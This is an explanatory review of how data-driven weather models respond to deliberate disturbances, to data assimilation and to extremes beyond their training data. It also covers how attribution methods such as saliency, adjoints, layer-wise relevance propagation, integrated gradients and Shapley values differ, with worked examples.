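All these tests examine only the finished forecast, so a model could pass them without any skill at predicting the weather. A program that ignored today's observations and returned a random day from ERA5 would produce a realistic spectrum and balances. Changing the input is a harder test because the forecast has to respond to the change.

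### Disturbing the atmosphere on purpose

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather disturbances whose effects meteorologists already know. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, x̄, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the model N would change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

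x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄]

Hakim and Masanam added a local disturbance to an average atmosphere that otherwise stays constant, so any change comes from the disturbance. They expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in training prevents this. Instead, its effects spread outwards at plausible speeds.

The hardest experiment lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind and every other variable unchanged. Air should first rush towards the low, then turn because of the Earth's rotation. After one hour, the model's winds blew inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, they had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six, they blew nearly along the height contours, and the low's depth had fallen from 100 metres to 58. A similar low on the equator, where the rotation has little effect, drew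 air straight towards its centre.

The other experiments also gave recognisable weather. Steady heating in the tropics produced the expected winds nearby and a train of waves reaching the middle latitudes. A trough near Japan produced a surface storm to its east. Lows in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes if their pressure was at least about 5 hPa below normal, while weaker ones died out.

This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than common weather patterns, because a height dip with no matching wind almost never occurs in ERA5. The agreement is mostly qualitative, though. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so a response with the right shape could still have the wrong strength.

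### The missing butterfly effect

In physics-based models, very small errors grow quickly where thunderstorms release heat, then spread to larger scales and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Each further reduction in the initial error therefore adds less forecast time. Selz and Craig (2023) found in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that Pangu-Weather did not show this fast early growth.

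Other AI weather models have the same problem as Pangu-Weather. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) found that none of the AI models it tested reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors grew rapidly at first, but only because of numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models that produce sets of possible forecasts. Errors moved to larger scales as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid growth at the start.

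*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* gives strong evidence that blurring is not the main reason the models lack the butterfly effect. The study compared 12 networks of identical design, all trained with the same squared-error loss on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks differed only in how much of the system they saw. Those given just the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. Those given all the variables at short intervals showed something close to it, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger.

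The authors then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version lacked the fast growth and stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version came close to the physics-based growth but lost its skill after 2.0 days. This result is harder to interpret because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and errors from repeated steps could account for some of the lost skill. The one-hour version also produced variations at the smallest scales that ERA5 barely contains.

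Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect does little harm to everyday forecasts. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explains that measurement errors are still large enough to make the effect negligible by comparison. Selz and Craig estimated in 2023 that it would become the main source of error growth if initial uncertainty fell to 10–20% of its present level. The failure already matters to anyone using a data-driven model to estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted, because the model may put the limit too far ahead or show no limit.

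### Using the models in data assimilation

Data assimilation tests responses much closer to the size of real forecast errors. An ensemble Kalman filter runs many slightly different short forecasts and uses their differences to spread each observation's influence to variables that no instrument measured. For a wind w and an observed pressure p, the correction is

Δw = [cov(w, p) / (var(p) + r)] × (p observed − p forecast)

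where r is the observation's error variance. Suppose that, across the ensemble, pressure over Iceland has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −3 with the westerly wind over Scotland, and that r is 1. If a barometer in Iceland reads 2 hPa lower than forecast, the filter strengthens the wind by 1.2 metres per second. The correction is only as good as the covariance, so the forecasts must vary together in a physical way.

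Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, made this a severe test by giving the filter only real surface-pressure observations. Every six hours, the filter estimated covariances from 80 forecasts, used the observations to correct the forecast states, and started the next forecasts from the corrected states. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, SFNO (another data-driven model) and one version of NeuralGCM all became unstable within four weeks. A NeuralGCM version with built-in randomness remained stable, but its errors were at least 20% larger than those of NOAA's physics-based model.

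When Slivinski and colleagues filtered noise out of the corrections to GraphCast, the cycle of forecasts and corrections stayed stable. But GraphCast's height errors were nearly three times those of the physics-based model, even though it fitted the pressure observations about as well, because the link between surface pressure and the heights above had become too weak. In a separate test with a single observation, the physics-based model produced a gravity wave, a ripple that helps the atmosphere regain balance after a disturbance, but GraphCast did not.

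Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*. GraphCast ran only the ensemble of 20 forecasts, while a physics-based model ran the central forecast. The system used observations from sources including weather balloons, aircraft and satellites, and after each six-hour cycle it recentred the ensemble on the new central analysis. Over a month, GraphCast's ensemble had about the same spread as a physics-based ensemble and slightly smaller errors, except near the top of the model.

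Toedtli and colleagues call the earlier breakdowns the exception because several other groups have also kept such systems stable. But their design made GraphCast's task easier. Recentring stopped errors in its average state from building up, and the many observations left less for the covariances to fill in. The result shows that GraphCast can carry realistic forecast differences forward for six hours at a time. Toedtli and colleagues leave the question of whether it could run the whole cycle alone to a future experiment. The answer matters to weather centres because it bears on whether data-driven models can replace the physics-based model that supplies their starting conditions.

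### Why the right response may have the wrong cause

In one of their hurricane experiments with Pangu-Weather, Hakim and Masanam set the initial humidity to zero, and a storm that had grown rapidly in moist air decayed. A real hurricane would also decay in dry air, because it gets its energy from condensing water vapour. But a network that had learned only that hurricanes occur in moist air would make the same forecast. Pangu-Weather does not calculate the heat released by condensation, and Hakim and Masanam describe what it has learned as an association between water vapour and storm development.

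Removing all the moisture cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more informative experiment would dry only the air that feeds the storm in one run and only other air in a second run, then compare the forecasts. The same problem affects every input, and GraphCast has hundreds of millions of them, so researchers cannot change each one by hand.

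## How do they handle weather more extreme than their training data?

Storms stronger than any in the training data can help show whether a network has learned physical laws or only associations. A network that has learned how condensation, pressure and wind strengthen one another should let such a storm keep growing, while one that has learned what storms usually look like should forecast something closer to a typical storm. Possible failure on such storms is the most serious practical reason to distrust these models, because people most need warnings of weather that nobody in their area has experienced, and a warming climate brings more of it.

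A network that fails to extrapolate may still have learned a useful approximation, though. The vapour pressure of saturated air is about 23 hPa at 20 degrees Celsius, 42 at 30 degrees and 74 at 40. A straight line through the values at 20 and 30 degrees is off by only about 1 hPa at 25 degrees, but is 12 hPa too low at 40. A network trained only on air between 20 and 30 degrees could learn this line, forecast well for years and fail in the first 40-degree heatwave.

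### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation directly. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example. They created gray swans by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early data-driven model from Nvidia that takes relatively little compute to train.

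They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, which falls as the storm intensifies. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random parameters. They then ran the networks on all 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each.

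| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random quarter of the snapshots, none containing a strong tropical cyclone | About as good as Full |
| noTC | Every snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the total | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| noWP | Snapshots with such pressures in the western Pacific | Every western Pacific storm strengthened, but less well forecast than with Full |
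| noNA | Snapshots with such pressures in the North Atlantic | Every North Atlantic storm strengthened, but less well forecast than with Full |

Because Rand did as well as Full, the smaller amount of data cannot explain noTC's failure. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. Nearly all the Full and Rand forecasts for Lee reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Every noTC forecast weakened the storm at first, then kept it above 980 hPa for the whole five days. A forecaster relying on noTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. When Sun and colleagues started noTC from storms already below 988 hPa, it weakened them towards the range in its training data. A few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the run was becoming numerically unstable.

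The usual scores did not reveal this. The noTC networks did as well as the others at forecasting global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the tracks of the strongest storms.

noTC's training data did contain pressures below 988 hPa, in the winter storms of the middle latitudes. Those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, not from condensation, and their winds depend less closely on their pressure. They did not help. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did, even though the inputs implicitly tell the network where a storm is, which would have allowed it to treat strong storms as a feature of one region. The western Pacific was the harder test, since it supplied about half of the cyclones that noTC lacked and the Atlantic only about 9%. The noWP networks still matched Full on 3 of 13 storms there.

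So FourCastNet learned something about intense cyclones that applies across oceans, but could not work it out from weak ones. This is strong evidence that it had not learned a general law of how cyclones intensify. The evidence about other models is weaker because Sun and colleagues tested only this one, though they expect the result to hold for models that learn in the same way. Enforcing gradient-wind balance would not necessarily fix the failure, since the winds of the Full networks were no closer to that balance than those of noTC.

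### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on real records instead of deleted storms. They counted a record whenever the value in a quarter-degree grid cell went beyond every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

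Over the whole year, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had lower errors than HRES, but on record-breaking weather alone HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time, by the widest margin in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only slightly for heat and wind records. Results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if the most extreme training value in each place were a soft cap.

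However, a local record may not be new to a global model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rain behind the 2024 Dubai floods up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. They could probably do this because similar storms had occurred elsewhere, as with FourCastNet's cyclones.

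The linear growth in error does not require a cap either. If forecast and observed departures from normal follow bell curves, the average forecast on days with an observed departure y is

E[forecast | y] = ACC × (F/A) × y

where F, A and ACC are the departure sizes and correlation in the formula that Bonavita uses. Squared-error training favours F = ACC × A, so the average forecast is ACC² × y. With a correlation of 0.9, a day 10 degrees above normal gets a forecast 8.1 degrees above normal, and a day 20 degrees above normal gets 16.2. The shortfall doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 degrees without any extrapolation problem. A model with the same correlation and full-sized departures, which is roughly what HRES provides, would fall short by only 1 and 2 degrees.

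Scoring only the days when a record fell can reward a model that forecasts extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, though on a much smaller sample, so the way they selected events probably does not explain all of its lead.

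However, a detail in their methods counts against extrapolation being the whole explanation. They report that operational GraphCast had its final training on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the records of 2020. This version also did worse than HRES on those records, so something in the training other than their absence must have contributed.

### Other reasons for weak extremes

Forecasts of extremes may be too weak because squared-error loss favours smooth forecasts, extremes are rare, a quarter-degree grid cannot represent the sharpest winds, and ERA5 makes cyclones too weak. Sun's Rand and noTC networks differed only in whether their training data included strong storms, so only that can explain the gap between them. It cannot explain why forecasts from the Full networks, which were trained on strong storms, were also somewhat too weak.

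Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, come closer to separating the other causes. They trained three versions of AIFS with nearly the same architecture and compared them on cyclones from 2022 to 2024:

- After training on ERA5 alone, the model made storms too weak from 12 hours onwards.
- After further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, one six-hour step at a time, its pressure forecasts were about as good as those of the IFS, and better beyond 36 hours.
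- After the same further training over autoregressive runs of up to three days, as in the operational AIFS, its tracks were excellent but its storms were again far too weak.

Four-day forecasts of Cyclone Mocha's central pressure in 2023 were 946 hPa with single-step training, 959 hPa from the IFS and 971 hPa with multi-step training, compared with an observed 944 hPa. The single-step and multi-step versions differed only in how far ahead the loss penalised errors, so that choice accounts for most of the cyclone's weakness in the operational setup. Neither version had added physics, and both used squared error. The improvement over training on ERA5 alone suggests that ERA5's weak cyclones also contributed, although the extra training itself may have helped. Single-step training lost some of the accuracy on large-scale weather that multi-step training brings.

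Central pressure is easier to represent on a coarse grid than peak wind. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) notes that a quarter-degree reanalysis smooths out the strongest gusts, and uses observed intensities for training instead. WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind (2026) described in *Nature* in August, takes a similar approach, learning from both global analyses and a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it gave an average of a day or more of extra lead time on track, intensity and size over leading operational models, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Forecasts can also be corrected afterwards. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that such a correction cut AIFS's intensity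 error in rapidly strengthening storms from about 70 knots to 23. All the systems in that comparison still underestimated the peak of some of these storms.

### Skill that training removes

A network can also lose an ability it had earlier in training. In *How does an AI Weather Model Learn to Forecast Extreme Weather?*, Baiman, Barnes and Mahesh (2025) saved a copy of the data-driven model SFNO's parameters at every training checkpoint and tested the copies on nine extreme events. SFNO learned to forecast heatwaves much as it learned to forecast ordinary days. For tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of very moist air), they found evidence that it acquired information and later lost it.

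Their follow-up, *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones* (Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes, 2026), focuses on cyclone intensity. For some storms in unusually moist surroundings, SFNO's skill rose and then fell as training went on. The researchers suggest that the network may have unlearned the link between moisture and intensity. This is plausible, but the association with moist air does not establish it.

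The grid and the architecture presumably did not change during training, so neither can have made the lost skill impossible. The training objective is a more likely cause. Cyclones cover about half a percent of the globe, so a parameter change that makes every cyclone forecast slightly worse can still lower the average error if it improves the forecast elsewhere. A finished model that forecasts storms as too weak may therefore have forecast them better earlier in training. Baiman and colleagues propose retaining information from earlier checkpoints, and their 2025 study offers initial evidence that this helps.

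### Do probabilistic models narrow the gap?

Most of the failures so far come from deterministic models, which issue one smoothed forecast. Probabilistic models issue a set of forecasts, and a few of these can show an extreme that the average hides. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) respond to Zhang and colleagues in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, arguing that comparing an estimate of the average with HRES, which forecasts one possible course of the weather, confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

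One study compared two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with the 50-member IFS ensemble on near-surface temperature over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS score for record heat by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Although the IFS solves physical equations, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every one of its members, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

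The ranking depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The figures above use the operational analysis, on which both AI models had their final training. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the IFS scored better on records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore tested the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models still did better, by 7–10% at three days ahead and 16–19% at three and a half days. This is good evidence that they forecast record heat better than the IFS did in 2022, but it covers one year and one variable. *Beyond the record* (2026), another test of probabilistic forecasts, also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

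*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) found that the IFS missed observed high temperatures at ten times the rate of a very large SFNO ensemble. Part of that advantage comes from ensemble size alone, because the true value falls above every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble about once in 51 cases, and less often as members are added.

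AI models still handle cyclones less well than heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) with the IFS ensemble on 178 storms of hurricane strength. FGN located about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that met the study's track-scoring criteria more accurately than the IFS ensemble did. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but both FGN and GenCast made those winds too weak, while the IFS stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. The storms FGN and GenCast forecast were closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to the stronger storms in the analyses used for their final training, possibly because their initial training on ERA5 still influences them.

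Despite these errors, the models still reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between wind and central pressure was −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. A storm can therefore be too weak and still have winds that rise as its pressure falls. Chalumeau and colleagues note that reproducing this relationship does not show that a model has learned the mechanism behind it.

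Neither Wessel's study nor Chalumeau's withheld extremes from training, so neither shows whether a probabilistic model would pass Sun's test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closest, with a rainfall test that removed 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of a generative model called StormGen. Given only a withheld storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, StormGen generated storms well inside the excluded range. A forecasting model would not have that instruction, because forecasters don't know in advance whether a storm will become extreme.

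## What do the standard explanation methods compute?

Most standard explanation methods can score all of GraphCast's roughly 470 million input numbers without changing each one and rerunning the forecast. Some compute a sensitivity, which is how much the forecast would change if an input changed slightly. Others compute an attribution, which is an input's share of the forecast, or of the difference between the forecast and a reference forecast. Researchers usually draw both as coloured maps, which makes them easy to confuse.

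A formula small enough to check by hand shows how explanation methods differ. Wind carries water vapour at a rate f = u·q, the moisture flux, where u is the wind speed and q the humidity. With u = 10 metres per second and q = 8 grams of vapour per kilogram of air, the flux is 80. Because this model is fully known, any difference between two methods' results comes from the methods.

### Choosing one number to explain

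Each GraphCast step outputs 236 million numbers. Storing the derivative of every output with respect to every input would take about 10¹⁷ values, or more than 400 petabytes. Researchers therefore begin by choosing a target, a single number J that they can calculate from the forecast. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) gives the central pressure of a cyclone, the strength of a front and the total rain over a region as examples.

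An explanation applies only to the quantity it was computed for. Errico warns that a map of what affects the average spin of the air in a box does not show how the storm's central pressure would respond to the same changes. Averaging can also hide an effect. If extra moisture would strengthen the wind in one half of the box and weaken it equally in the other, its effect on the average wind is zero. Higgs and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their three-equation test system. One input mattered largely through its effect on one output, and scores that combined all three outputs hid this.

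### Saliency

Saliency is the gradient of the target:

Aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how much the forecast would change per unit of change in an input. For the moisture flux, it is 8 for wind and 10 for humidity, because one extra metre per second of wind adds 8 units of flux and one extra gram per kilogram of humidity adds 10.

This does not mean that humidity matters more. If humidity is in kilograms per kilogram, the two saliencies become 0.008 and 10, although the air is the same. To compare different variables, someone must first decide how large a change in each is realistic. Image researchers often keep only the size of the gradient, but a meteorologist also needs its sign to know whether more moisture would strengthen or weaken the storm.

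A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and machine-learning software can apply the chain rule of calculus backwards through all of them. Training uses this backward pass to find how the error depends on each parameter. Continuing the pass to the inputs gives the saliency of every input at once, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) notes that this calculation takes a single function call.

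### Tangent-linear and adjoint models

Meteorologists were doing the same calculation with physics-based models long before anyone applied it to weather networks. If one model step is xₙ₊₁ = M(xₙ), a small change δx in the state grows or shrinks approximately as

δxₙ₊₁ = Mₙ δxₙ

Mₙ is the matrix of the step's derivatives, evaluated at the state the forecast has reached. Each entry is the change in one output per unit change in one input. The tangent-linear model runs this equation forward to calculate the effect of one particular disturbance. Finding the sensitivity to every input this way would take one run per input, and the IFS's state has about a billion values, according to Chrust and Massart's ECMWF lecture *Tangent Linear and Adjoint Models for Variational Data Assimilation*.

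The adjoint model avoids this by starting from the target and working backwards with the transposed matrices:

∂J/∂x₀ = M₀ᵀ M₁ᵀ … M_{N−1}ᵀ ∂J/∂x_N

In a toy model, tomorrow's wind is 0.5 times today's wind plus 2 times today's moisture, and tomorrow's moisture is 0.9 times today's. The target is the wind in two days, so its sensitivities to that day's wind and moisture are 1 and 0. One step back, its sensitivities to tomorrow's wind and moisture are 0.5 and 2. A second step back, to today, gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for wind and 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 for moisture. One backward run therefore finds the effects of all of today's inputs. Chrust and Massart estimate that such a run takes two to three times as much computation as the forecast, however many inputs there are.

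Errico applied an adjoint to a 24-hour forecast of a rapidly deepening cyclone in February 1982. The target was the average spin of the lower atmosphere in a box. One degree of warming at the point most sensitive to temperature had about nine times the effect of a one-metre-per-second change in wind at the point most sensitive to wind. He then changed the humidity over a 2,000-kilometre square by one gram per kilogram, adding moisture where the sensitivity was positive and removing it where the sensitivity was negative. The adjoint predicted a 14% rise in spin, and rerunning the full model gave 12%. Adding one gram per kilogram everywhere in the square had a seventh of the effect, because the positive and negative regions largely cancelled.

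The backward pass through a neural network is this same calculation. Chrust and Massart tell their students that PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, implements the adjoint method. In practice, a network's derivatives take less effort to obtain, because modellers have traditionally written adjoints by hand or with special tools. Some physical processes are also hard to differentiate. Thunderstorms in a model switch on abruptly, for example, so ECMWF uses simplified, smoothed formulas for such processes, and its adjoint is not the exact derivative of the IFS. Newer physics-based models are becoming easier to differentiate. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes a regional model rewritten so that software can differentiate it automatically, although it still approximates the derivatives of its radiation tables. A network's derivatives are exact up to rounding, but they describe the network,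 which may be wrong about the atmosphere.

Both calculations are accurate only for small changes over limited times. In a chaotic three-variable system, Chrust and Massart find that the linear estimate works over 5 steps for every disturbance they try, but over 50 steps it works only for very small ones, and over 500 it fails.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the saliency is zero, although reducing x to 0 would reduce f from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a network's rain forecast stopped rising above a certain moisture level, a saliency map for a very wet day would assign zero saliency to moisture.

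### Input times gradient

The simplest attribution multiplies each input by its gradient:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, this method gives exactly what each input contributes. For the moisture flux, it gives 10 × 8 = 80 for wind and 8 × 10 = 80 for humidity, which add up to 160, twice the output. The flux would be zero if either factor were zero, so the method assigns the full flux to each.

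The formula also depends on a reference point, because it is a straight-line estimate of f(x) − f(0), the difference between the forecast and the model's output when every input is zero. Developers usually standardise a network's inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the typical spread, so zero means average weather. Suppose the average wind is 5 and the average humidity 6. Applying the formula to departures from these averages gives 5 × 8 = 40 for wind and 2 × 10 = 20 for humidity. These add up to 60, but the flux is only 50 above its value at average wind and humidity. Measuring inputs from their averages has changed the result, and a reader of the finished map might not know that this was done.

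### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the prediction as a quantity to share out. Each neuron k adds up contributions zⱼₖ from the neurons j in the layer below, where zⱼₖ is the value of neuron j times the weight of the connection. Starting at the output, the method divides each neuron's relevance R among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the inputs. The epsilon rule is

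Rⱼ = Σₖ [zⱼₖ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ + ε)] Rₖ

Suppose one neuron forecasts 5 millimetres of rain by adding 6 for moist air and 3 for rising air and subtracting 4 for a dry layer above. With ε close to zero, these inputs receive relevance shares of 6, 3 and −4. ε matters when large contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 100 and −99.9 sum to 0.1, so without ε the inputs would receive 1,000 and −999 times the neuron's relevance. An ε of 0.1 halves these shares, but half the relevance is then lost.

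In many networks, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as input times gradient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this holds when ε is negligible and the network uses only ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the core of the argument. If neuron k's relevance is its value zₖ times its gradient gₖ, the share passing to neuron j is (zⱼₖ/zₖ) · zₖgₖ = zⱼₖgₖ. The zₖ cancels, and adding up over k leaves neuron j's value times its gradient. Ancona and colleagues also found that with some smoother units, such as sigmoids, the rule could give a few inputs huge scores.

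A popular variant, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, shares relevance among positive contributions only:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺] Rₖ

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the rain example, moist air now gets 3.3 millimetres, rising air 1.7 and the dry layer nothing, so the map no longer shows the strongest evidence against rain. The result is stranger when the forecast is negative. If sunshine contributes +4 degrees and a cold wind −9, the forecast is a fall of 5 degrees. Sunshine is the only positive contribution, so it receives the whole −5, and the map attributes the cooling to the sun. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) explains that the fraction in the rule is never negative, so each input's share is either zero or has the same sign as the prediction.

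*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) reports that the rule's maps are smoother than those of the gradient methods, which is part of its appeal. The rule can also suit a target that cannot be negative. Higgs and colleagues consider it a natural choice for a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite and lightning data, where forecasters care mostly about the strongest echoes. I would avoid it for changes in temperature, wind or pressure, where opposing influences matter as much as supporting ones.

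### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible input. Their own method uses only the gradients of the function, so it cannot do this. It requires an explicit baseline x′, a reference input:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The calculation averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. For the flat-topped function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the function's output that saliency missed.

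The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For the moisture flux with the average day (5, 6) as baseline, wind rises by 5 while humidity averages 7 along the line, so wind gets 5 × 7 = 35. Humidity rises by 2 while wind averages 7.5, so humidity gets 2 × 7.5 = 15. The total is 50, which equals 80 − 30. A real network needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, which is practical even for a large model. However, the points along the line are blends of two weather states, and some blends may be weather that could not occur.

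### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs. The method begins at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and notes how much the output changes at each switch. An input's score is its average over every possible order:

Aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

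S runs over all groups of inputs that do not include i, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. For the moisture flux, starting from (5, 6), switching the wind to its actual value first raises the flux from 30 to 60, and switching the humidity then raises it to 80. Switching the humidity first raises the flux from 30 to 40, and switching the wind then raises it to 80. The average contribution is 35 for wind and 15 for humidity, the same as with integrated gradients.

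Whether the methods agree depends on the function. For f = u·q², where u is wind and q is humidity, evaluated at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign 1/3 to wind and 2/3 to humidity, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. Both pairs add up to 1, the total change in the output. Integrated gradients raise the two inputs together, and all along that path the output is twice as sensitive to humidity as to wind. Shapley values switch each input on completely, one after the other, and average over the two possible orders. In each order, the second input is assigned the whole output, because the output is zero until both are present.

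Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different answers without either being mistaken. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that each method is the only one to satisfy its own list of reasonable conditions, and the lists differ in one item. Integrated gradients must share credit in proportion to the inputs whenever the output depends only on their sum. If the output never falls as an input rises, Shapley values must never lower that input's score when it rises. A researcher has to decide which condition matters more, and for a weather forecast neither seems obviously right.

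Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for large models. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so researchers merge inputs into larger groups or approximate. Deep SHAP, a common approximation for neural networks, calculates the values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its result depends on the network's structure. For x₁·x₂·x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of zero, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first.

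Software packages also differ in what they substitute for an input that is switched off. Some versions average the model's output over past cases that share the values of the inputs still switched on. An input that the model does not use can then receive a non-zero score. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a simple diabetes model that used only three of its ten variables, and the other seven all received non-zero scores. When they filled in baseline values instead, those seven scored zero.

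### One flux, several questions

The values for the moisture flux at u = 10 and q = 8 are now as follows. The last three rows apply to both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

| Calculation | Wind | Humidity | Sum | What a forecaster learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 8 | 10 | not meaningful | How much the flux would change per unit of each input |
| Input times gradient | 80 | 80 | 160 | What each input would contribute if the model were a simple sum |
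| From baseline (0, 0) | 40 | 40 | 80 | Why there is any flux at all |
| From baseline (5, 6) | 35 | 15 | 50 | Why the flux is higher than on an average day |
| From baseline (10, 2) | 0 | 60 | 60 | Why it is higher than yesterday, which was as windy but drier |

The formula u·q is the same in every row, and only the question changes. Wind gets a zero in the last row because the two days being compared are equally windy, so wind cannot explain the difference between them. Wind still matters to moisture flux, but a reader who saw that row without its baseline could easily conclude that the model ignores it.

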